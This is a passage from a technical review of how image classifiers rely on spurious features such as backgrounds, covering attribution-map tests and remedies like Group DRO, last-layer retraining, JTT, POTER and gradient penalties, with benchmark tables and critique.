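Another test of attribution maps is whether networks with better-looking maps also behave better. Chang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with various methods for reducing reliance on the background. For each network, they measured how well a pixel's brightness in the map predicts whether it belongs to the bird. A score of 100 means every bird pixel is brighter than every background pixel. They compared this score with the network's accuracy on images where the background doesn't match the bird.

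| Training | Overlap of map and bird | Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 76.1% |
| Strong penalty on gradients outside the bird | 57.7 | 72.4% |
| Added pictures with the bird painted out | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Three remedies combined | 50.2 | 90.6% |

The network with the best maps had the lowest accuracy of the four. Painting out the bird raised accuracy by 9.5 points and left the overlap almost unchanged. Across all the trained networks, overlap explained 8% of the variation in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds ($R^2 = 0.08$) and 0.4% on matched backgrounds.

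The penalised network is a special case because its training directly rewarded dark backgrounds in the gradient map, which a network might produce while still relying on the background. Accuracy also depends on how well a network recognises birds, so it is an imperfect measure of reliance on the background.

The same researchers measured reliance on the background more directly, using the nine-class photographs of Xiao and colleagues. They replaced each object's background with one from another class and recorded how much the predicted probability of that other class rose. The increase was 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training and only slightly smaller, at 9.2 points, for the network whose maps overlapped most with the object. It was 7.4 points for a network trained on pictures with the object painted out, although that network's maps were barely better than with ordinary training.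 But the least affected network, at 6.8 points, also had good maps, and the correlation between overlap and accuracy was stronger here than on Waterbirds ($R^2 = 0.4$). Maps evidently contain some information about reliance, but how much depends on the dataset and on how the networks were trained.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, came to a similar view after testing many more architectures. They outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If $a_{\text{bg}}$ and $a_{\text{fg}}$ are a network's accuracies with a noisy background and a noisy object, and $\bar{a}$ is their mean, its relative foreground sensitivity is

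$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so the score lies between −1 and 1. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A higher score means the network depends more on the object.

All the networks classified at least 90% of the clean pictures correctly, yet their sensitivity scores differed considerably. Vision transformers, for example, became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise increased, while ResNets didn't. Moayeri and colleagues report that saliency methods alone did not capture the trends they found by intervening on the network's input with noise. Noise corrupts a background rather than replacing it with a misleading one, so their test measures something slightly different from reliance on a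 spurious correlation.

### Maps of the training images

Three recent methods use attribution maps more systematically. One searches the training images for the shortcut, which solves the problem of the missing patch.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* starts with a trained network, a test image and the training images. For each training image, it calculates how the network's parameters $\theta$ would have to change to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on that image, and compares this with the change that would reduce the loss on the test image. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

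$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{training image}),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{test image})\big)$$

If $S$ is positive, learning from the training image would help with the test image, and if $S$ is negative, it would hurt. The derivative of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of which parts of that image matter.

When the network classified a sheep without a patch as a cow, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, wrongly suggesting that the network had used the right part of the image and still made a mistake. The most influential training images showed sheep with the patch, and the new maps highlighted the patch.

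To check the maps, the researchers kept only the brightest 20% of pixels in a training image and trained the network on it for one more step. On average, the loss on the test image fell by 0.08, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. This test changes the network's training, so it is better evidence than how the maps look.

In a small dataset of dogs, ships and cars, they also varied the share of dog pictures that carried a patch. As the share rose, the network mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the training maps lay inside the patch. This is the expected pattern, but part of it could arise because a coloured square is conspicuous and more of the training images contained one. Putting the patch on equal shares of all three classes would test this, as the balanced watermarks did for ordinary maps.

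### Comparing maps across networks

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares the average maps of three networks. The first is the network under investigation. The second learns the same task from data in which the label and the suspected attribute are roughly balanced, and the third learns to predict the attribute itself. For CelebA, these would be a possibly biased hair-colour classifier, a fairer one and a gender classifier. The method then works as follows:

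1. Draw a map for each test image and each network, usually with Grad-CAM.
2. Divide the maps into regions, such as the cells of a grid, and rank the regions of each map by average importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the first and third rankings whatever a linear fit to the second can predict, and correlate what remains.

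A high correlation means that the hair-colour classifier's attribution maps differ from those of the fairer classifier in the same regions that the gender classifier's maps highlight. Comparing the networks on the same images removes much of the salience effect, because a bright or sharp-edged region should stand out in the maps of all three.

The researchers trained the first network on 10,000 CelebA images that included only 25 non-blond women and 25 blond men. The correlation was about 0.96 for a ResNet-50 and 0.85 for another convolutional network. Across all their datasets, which also included chest X-rays and brain scans, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on CelebA. A map can also show how much each image region contributes to the correlation. On CelebA, this map highlighted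 the lower face when the shortcut was strong and more of the hair when it was weak.

They also tested whether these regions matter. Near the end of the network, they turned down the features from regions that the map linked to gender and turned up those it linked to hair colour. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while the same adjustments in the wrong places left it at about 21% on average. The other CelebA network gained less, rising from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, one network improved by about 4 points and the other got slightly worse. Strong adjustments can reverse a region's contribution rather than just remove it, so ignoring the lower face might not be enough to produce the large gain.

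OSCAR needs images in which the same region always shows roughly the same thing, which suits aligned faces better than birds in varying positions. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. At this image size, a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 values, stretched to cover the picture, so neighbouring regions are bound to be similar. The test therefore probably overstates the evidence. The method also requires attribute labels and a balanced training set, so the user must already suspect the attribute. A user with labels for the test images could measure worst-group accuracy directly, so OSCAR is mainly useful for suggesting where in the image the shortcut lies.

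An average over the whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore apply the same comparison to each image separately. Each image gets one map of regions linked to the attribute and another of regions linked to the task. An algorithm then sorts these pairs of maps into a few recurring patterns, usually eight. (Lapuschkin and colleagues had already clustered LRP maps in 2019, but a person had to inspect the clusters and decide which ones showed a shortcut.)

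On Waterbirds, the task maps were brightest near the centre, where the birds tend to be, and the background maps were more spread out. When the researchers used these patterns to pick the riskiest fifth of new images, that fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors on all five datasets.

Covering parts of the image gave a less clear result. On Waterbirds, hiding the eighth of the image most strongly linked to the task lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 18.5 points, while hiding a random eighth lowered it by 2.6. Hiding the eighth most strongly linked to the background raised accuracy by 1.1 points but didn't shrink the gap between the best and worst groups. This confirms that the task maps find regions the network needs, but not that the background maps find the source of the shortcut. The background maps may still be right, since the network could have read the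 background from the water or forest that remained visible.

A region of the map is bright if both networks rank it higher than the third network would predict, but also if both rank it lower, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers warn that brightness therefore doesn't measure how important a region is to the network, or prove that the region causes the shortcut.

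### From a map to a test

All these findings suggest using maps to decide what to test. For the horse classifier, this could go as follows.

1. **Draw maps for a random sample of images.** Include misclassified ones and, if possible, training images, since the cause of an error may be missing from the test image. An edge filter's output for the same images shows what would stand out without any network.
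2. **State a hypothesis that could be wrong.** "The watermark matters" is too vague, because it would also be true of a suppressor. "Adding the watermark makes the network more likely to answer 'horse'" names a feature, a class and a direction.
3. **Change only the watermark.** Add it to pictures of cars and remove it completely from pictures of horses, then count how many predictions change. As a control, make an equally conspicuous change that was never linked to a class, such as adding an unfamiliar logo.
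4. **Compare the directions of the changes.** If the network uses the watermark as a shortcut, adding it should favour "horse" and removing it should favour "car". If both edits simply cause more mistakes in both classes, the network may be reacting to unfamiliar pictures or may have lost a suppressor.
5. **Measure the damage.** Collect horses without the watermark and cars with it, and report the accuracy of each group separately.

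If the watermark makes no more difference than the control, the network probably doesn't rely on it, however bright it was in the maps. The network could still rely on something else that the maps didn't highlight, such as a blurred background, so it's worth measuring accuracy on any other labeled groups.

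## How well do reweighting and retraining reduce the reliance?

Group labels can show that a network relies on the background, and can also help train one that relies on it less. The simplest remedies change only how much each image counts during training. They differ mainly in how many group labels they need, which matters because labelling every training image is expensive.

### Group DRO

ERM can neglect the waterbirds on land because they make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

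$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Training only on the current worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight $q_g$ and shift the weights gradually. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, all with the same probability, and draw an image from it.
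2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the image, multiplied by its group's new weight.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.5 (a large value, to make the change visible), and the first image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{1} = 0.68$. Rescaling brings this weight to 0.475 and the other three to 0.175 each. If the next image is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, that group's weight rises only from 0.175 to 0.182. The 56 waterbirds on land now have 47% of the weight in the objective.

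A simpler alternative is to draw images from every group equally often and keep the group weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues found this worked nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.0% worst-group accuracy, against 91.4% for Group DRO) but less well on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). Equal weights don't produce equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but a neural network's loss isn't convex, and finding the right weights would require solving the Group DRO problem anyway.

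### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

A large network can fit every training image. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so Group DRO has nothing left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO did better than ERM but reached only 76.9%.

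Stopping after a single pass through the data raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect (86.7% and 84.6%). Neither change helps by itself, since both lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. A network that can't fit every training image misclassifies some of them, and under ERM these come from the minority groups, which Group DRO protects. This agrees with the memorisation account in the section on why networks learn spurious features.

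Group DRO still generalises worse on small groups. With the strong penalty, its accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This raises the loss most for small groups and so increases their weight. With $C = 2$, it adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about a point.

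The group labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, including smiling and eyeglasses, giving 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. The experiment still depended on someone suspecting an attribute closely related to gender.

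### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed retraining only those weights. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer by logistic regression on a small set with the same number of images from each group.

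The idea came from an experiment on what ERM networks have learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
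| Background matches 95% of birds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches all birds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds classified the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a class score on Waterbirds is roughly the sum of the score for the bird alone and the score for the background alone. For example, if a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the network predicts "landbird". Refitting the last layer can reduce the forest's contribution while keeping the duck's. Networks trained with ERM have evidently learned both features, and much of their reliance on the background comes from how the last layer combines them.

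Unfamiliar backgrounds can also lower worst-group accuracy, even without a learned shortcut. The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its accuracy on ordinary images is barely higher than that of the network trained on images with the 95% correlation.

ImageNet pretraining might also explain why the networks represent birds so well, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without it, on stacked images like those described earlier. The top half showed a 0 or 1 as the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression on the frozen features could still recover the core feature well when that feature was another digit or a piece of clothing. For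 cars and trucks, this worked well only if at least 1% of the training images had a mismatched digit. So networks sometimes, but not always, represent features that they don't use in their predictions.

Sometimes the information disappears before the last layer, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*) refit the classifier on selected features from all layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

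Kirichenko and colleagues found that balanced held-out images work much better than balanced images the network has already trained on. This is probably because the network fits its training images so closely that their features look cleaner than those of new images. The held-out set can be small. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a set drawn from it with four equal groups has at most 728 images.

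### Finding the minority images without labels

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes to find minority images. Their method (JTT) trains a first network with ERM and stops early, before it can memorise the exceptions. It collects the misclassified training images in an error set $E$, then trains a second network in which each of these images counts $\lambda$ times:

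$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If the first network follows the background in 98% of the Waterbirds training images, it misclassifies about 235 of the 240 minority images and 91 of the 4,555 others, so 72% of its errors are minority images. Counting each misclassified image 50 times then raises the minority groups' share of the training data from 5% to 57%.

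JTT needs group labels for the validation images but not for the training images. Liu and colleagues use these labels to choose when to stop training the first network and how large $\lambda$ should be, and found them essential. On average over two image tasks and two text tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

Other methods try to infer each image's group. In June 2026, Garg and colleagues introduced neural classification trees, which build the inferred groups into the classifier:

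1. Train a network with one output per class.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch for the images the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong.
3. Train a separate output for each branch, and repeat the split if this helps.
4. Classify a new image by its highest-scoring branch, which gives both a class and a guess at the group.

After the first split, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond branch received 73% of the blond men. The trees reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The approach works only if minority images are harder to learn.

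Neural classification trees use no group labels, even for validation. ExMap, an earlier method that infers groups by clustering a trained network's attribution maps, doesn't use them either. JTT, the held-out version of DFR and many methods that infer groups still need group labels for validation. The difference is less clear on Waterbirds, because Garg and colleagues chose their settings on its balanced validation set, which only someone who knew about the backgrounds could have built.

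### Whitening the features

As the earlier two-feature example showed, a classifier that keeps its weights small prefers a large spurious feature to a small core feature. Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, rotates them into uncorrelated directions and rescales every direction to the same variance. In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues showed that the max-margin classifier on the original features minimises

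$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. After whitening, every $\lambda_k$ equals 1 and all directions cost the same.

They also derived the effect for simulated data with more noise inputs than examples. In one of their settings, the spurious feature is five times larger than the core feature and matches the label 90% of the time. Their formula implies that, after whitening, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious feature about 0.02.

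On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a ResNet-50 before fitting a linear classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. This accuracy was 23.6 points higher than with rescaling each feature separately. Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. It requires no group labels, but it relies on the high-variance directions being the spurious ones. On a text task where the spurious feature was the presence of words such as "never", whitening made no significant difference.

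### Reweighting when some labels are wrong

Methods that give more weight to images with a high loss have trouble with labelling mistakes, because mislabelled images also have a high loss. If the groups in Group DRO are based on the faulty labels, mislabelled images also end up in the wrong groups. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds would move about 350 landbirds on land into the group for waterbirds on land, where they would outnumber the 50 real waterbirds by seven to one.

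Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using the loss. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Their method, POTER, uses it to compare the training images with a reference set of validation images, which for Waterbirds come from the two minority groups. The cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and images can only match within the same class. For each training image $i$, the calculation gives a number $f_i$, which says how much the total cost would change if that image had slightly more weight. The image's weight in training is then

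$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Images that resemble the reference set count more, and the network trains only once.

On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means no change. These weights raise the minority groups' effective share of the training data from 5% to 36%. Weights also vary within a group. For example, a waterbird in front of both water and land gets a higher weight than one on open water.

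With the original labels, POTER had a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, slightly above Group DRO in the same comparison (90.6% and 89.3%). When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, POTER scored 85.3% and 78.2%, while Group DRO fell to 52.2% and 54.8%. They left the validation labels correct, and POTER depends on pretrained features that distinguish a mislabelled landbird from a real waterbird when both appear against a forest background.

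### When the minority images aren't typical

A few minority images may not represent their group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, October 2025) extends Group DRO to allow for this. An ambiguity set is the collection of possible test distributions that a method is designed to handle. In Group DRO, it contains every mixture of the training groups. The hierarchical version also allows the images within each group to change.

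The method moves each image's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the network as Group DRO does. The maximum distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

On the standard datasets, the hierarchical method scores only slightly higher than Group DRO, with 90.8% against 90.6% on Waterbirds and 90.4% against 89.3% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues also made a harder version of CelebA, in which the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do. Worst-group accuracy there was 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for the hierarchical method. On a version of Waterbirds where the training set's waterbirds on land are all waterfowl and the test set's are all seabirds, Group DRO scored 91.7% and the hierarchical method 93.7%. Mislabelled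 species in the original dataset help explain why these scores are higher than the standard ones. Good performance on a group can therefore depend on how closely the test images resemble the few training images, even when the group labels are correct.

### Comparing the results

The table gives worst-group accuracy first, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
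|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned for the worst group | Validation | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | Training and validation | 90.8% (92.6%) | 90.4% (92.7%) | Jo and colleagues (2025) |
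| DFR on training images | Training and validation | 90.2% (97.0%) | 80.7% (90.6%) | Jo and colleagues (2026) |
| DFR on held-out images | Validation | 92.1% (96.7%)* | 86.9% (91.1%)* | Garg and colleagues |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | Jo and colleagues (2026) |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% (93.3%)* | 81.1% (88.0%)* | Garg and colleagues |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% (92.7%) | 90.4% (91.2%) | Jo and colleagues (2026) |
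| ExMap | None | 92.5% (96.0%)* | 84.4% (91.8%)* | Garg and colleagues |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% (92.8%) | 86.1% (88.4%) | Garg and colleagues |
| Whitening | None | 13.5 points above the same classifier without it† | Significantly higher than without it† | Holstege and colleagues |

\* These results were copied from earlier papers, so their tuning may differ from that of the other rows.

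† These results are not comparable with the other rows because they are gains rather than accuracies, and they come from a linear classifier with balanced classes and a validation set as skewed as the training set.

All these methods improve greatly on ERM, but the results in the table aren't precise enough to rank the best ones. For Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard error of 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 points on CelebA, so the four CelebA scores between 86.9% and 90.4% are too close to rank. The two sets of figures for JTT also differ by almost 3 points on Waterbirds, which is more than many newer methods gain over their competitors.

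### The cost in average accuracy

Higher worst-group accuracy usually comes with lower average accuracy. Where the training correlation still holds, the background or gender helps classify hard images, so a classifier that stops using it makes some errors it would otherwise avoid. Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and 2.0 points lower on CelebA. DFR lost almost nothing on Waterbirds but about 4 points on CelebA.

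A small drop in average accuracy can mean many more errors. On the CelebA test set, Group DRO classified at least 74 more of the 180 blond men correctly than ERM did. But its average accuracy was 2.0 points lower, which over 19,962 images means about 400 more errors overall, so it must have made over 470 more errors on the other images. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common the minority group will be in use and how serious each kind of error is.

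### When a group is missing

Reweighting can only increase the influence of images already in the training set. If the Waterbirds training set had no mismatched backgrounds, each of its two remaining groups would be a whole class. Group DRO would balance the two classes but would not favor the bird over the background. JTT would also fail, because a network that relied on the background would classify every training image correctly and leave no errors to upweight. Neural classification trees would have no minority images to send to their hard branches.

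In the skin-lesion dataset described earlier, Group DRO can't protect the missing group, malignant lesions with a patch, and it doesn't help much with the others. On images without patches, Garg and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.923 for Group DRO and 0.922 for ERM. On all images, they quote 0.933 for Group DRO and 0.957 for ERM.

DFR can work when a group is missing from the training set if the held-out set contains that group and the network has still learned the core feature, as it did on Waterbirds. POTER also needs the minority groups in its validation set, and Jo and colleagues leave the case where those groups are absent as an open problem.

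Whitening can run without any minority images, but it can't identify which of two perfectly correlated features defines the label. In Holstege and colleagues' simulated data, their formula gives the core and spurious features almost equal contributions, about 0.5 each, as the correlation approaches 100%. When the two features point to different labels, their contributions nearly cancel, and the prediction is little better than a guess.

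## Can robustness training reduce leakage and spurious reliance?

Reweighting needs images that break the spurious correlation, and often someone has to label them. Robustness training needs neither, because it makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. On BlockMNIST, one form of it, adversarial training, stopped the gradient maps from highlighting the null block. There is much weaker evidence that adversarial training also stops networks from relying on backgrounds, and in some experiments it increased that reliance.

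### Penalising the input gradient

Adversarial training is slow because every training step has to search for an alteration that raises the loss. Input-gradient regularisation avoids the search by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss:

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\|_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A small change of length $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most about $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, so a network with short gradients should withstand small changes.

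Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the penalty to double backpropagation, a method from 1992. They trained convolutional networks on small images of digits and letters. The penalised networks were robust to images altered to fool other networks, but less robust to images altered to fool them specifically.

A common variant, here called the class-score penalty, penalises the gradient of the true class's score, $S_y$, instead of the gradient of the loss. The two penalties are easy to confuse.

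### The marginal-density penalty

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, is unusual in testing the same remedy on BlockMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues object that the class-score penalty limits the sensitivity of only the labelled class's score, so the other classes' scores may still change with the null block. They instead penalise a quantity that involves every class.

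The derivation treats the classifier as if it also described how common each image is. A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Suppose that $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to how often image $x$ occurs together with class $c$. Adding up the classes gives the marginal density, which says how often the image occurs at all:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$$

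The constant $Z$ makes the total over all possible images equal 1. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every image, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{S_c}\,\nabla_x S_c}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} = \sum_c p_c\,\nabla_x S_c$$

This is the average of the class-score gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The penalty is $\lambda$ times its length.

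For example, suppose there are two classes, and brightening one pixel raises $S_1$ at a rate of 3 and lowers $S_2$ at a rate of 1. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the weighted average is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 2.6$. If class 1 is the true label, the class-score penalty would use 3 instead.

At a probability of 0.99, the weighted average is 2.96, almost the same as the class-score gradient. The two penalties should therefore differ little on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, since the other classes have hardly any weight. This weakens the explanation that the new penalty works better because it covers all the classes. Any advantage would have to come from images that the network is unsure about or gets wrong, which are most common early in training.

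### Leakage on BlockMNIST

Yang and colleagues also propose a number for the amount of leakage. They apply integrated gradients with a black baseline to the pixels of the null block, $x_N$, and take the length of the resulting list of scores, averaged over images:

$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| x_N \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\alpha x_N)}{\partial x_N}\,d\alpha \right\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A score of zero would mean that no pixel in the null block received any attribution.

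The table shows results for a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an adversarial change in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and usually finds a more harmful one. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack that limits how much each pixel can change.

| Training | Leakage score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
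|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| Class-score penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Marginal-density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |

The marginal-density penalty reduces the leakage score by 38%, but the network makes almost eight times as many errors on clean images. PGD adversarial training reduces leakage by 37% and lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points. On this evidence, the penalty's main advantage is that it avoids PGD's repeated search for alterations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong penalty can make a network less sensitive to features it needs, and that adversarial training is still better for resisting attacks when there is enough computing power.

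The small difference between 2.259 and 2.313 is probably not meaningful. Yang and colleagues computed their penalty in three ways to avoid numerical errors, and obtained leakage scores of 2.259, 2.289 and 2.483 for the same MLP. The fastest version, which they describe as an approximation, replaces a difference of two gradients with the gradient of the difference, which is mathematically equal. The spread between the three scores therefore roughly shows how much the leakage score can vary for reasons other than the choice of penalty.

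The penalty reduced leakage less on other architectures. For a ResNet-18, the better of two versions lowered the leakage score from 4.113 to 3.057, while accuracy fell only from 99.48% to 99.16%. For VGG11, an older convolutional network, leakage fell from 3.418 to 2.878 and accuracy from 99.18% to 96.63%. The class-score penalty slightly increased leakage on VGG11. The accuracy lost for a given reduction in leakage therefore varies by architecture.

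It's also unclear why FGSM training barely helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that it resembles the class-score penalty and has the same weakness. A simpler explanation is that FGSM training failed to make the network robust, since the network classified no images correctly under the stronger attack.

The leakage score has a weakness because it depends on the scale of the class scores. Halving every class score would halve the leakage without changing any predicted label, and penalties on gradients tend to shrink the scores. Comparing the null block's attribution with the digit's would avoid this problem. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block.

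Even a perfect leakage score would describe only the attribution map, not how much the network relies on the null block. Yang and colleagues treat the two as the same, but in the blanking test the network relied little on the null block, so a penalty would have little reliance to remove.

### Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds

Networks do rely on the spurious features in CelebA and Waterbirds, so these datasets are a better test of whether the penalty reduces reliance. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34s on both. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its reported spread, then overall accuracy in brackets. The paper doesn't label the last row, but its text indicates that it combines the penalty with Group DRO.

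| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.9 ± 8.7% (94.9%) | 62.9 ± 0.1% (87.7%) |
| Group DRO | 59.4 ± 6.0% (95.0%) | 63.6 ± 0.2% (87.6%) |
| Class-score penalty | 82.7 ± 3.6% (92.1%) | 58.2 ± 1.2% (85.5%) |
| Marginal-density penalty | 85.6 ± 5.4% (92.3%) | 63.8 ± 2.8% (86.5%) |
| Marginal-density penalty with Group DRO | 83.0 ± 4.7% (93.6%) | 73.8 ± 2.3% (90.5%) |

On CelebA, the marginal-density penalty raises worst-group accuracy by 36 points. The older class-score penalty achieves most of this gain, and the difference between the two is within the spread. On Waterbirds, the marginal-density penalty has no clear effect by itself, and the class-score penalty lowers worst-group accuracy. Combining the marginal-density penalty with Group DRO is about 10 points better than using either alone on Waterbirds, but no better than using the penalty alone on CelebA.

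The Group DRO results are surprisingly low. Earlier experiments with Group DRO and no gradient penalty reached about 89% on CelebA and 91% on Waterbirds. Even the combined result on Waterbirds is far below that 91%.

The training setup probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues trained for 50 passes through CelebA and 300 through Waterbirds, and they mention neither early stopping nor a strong penalty on large weights. Group DRO loses much of its benefit without such measures (see the previous section). But it still reached 76.9% on Waterbirds without these measures, so something else must have lowered the new baseline, perhaps the smaller network or its starting weights.

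Two other details complicate the comparison:

- Yang and colleagues reweighted each training batch so that all groups counted equally. If they did this for every row, as their description suggests, even the "ordinary" network used group labels. The experiment then can't show what the penalty would achieve without them.
- The penalised networks appear to have used a learning rate ten times lower than the other two. Over a fixed number of passes, a lower rate acts somewhat like early stopping, which is known to help when groups count equally.

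The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because a network with a different penalty, score matching, was trained at the same lower rate and reached only 59.8% on CelebA. But the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A fairer test would give every method the same learning rate and choose each method's other settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

### Adding the same function to every class score

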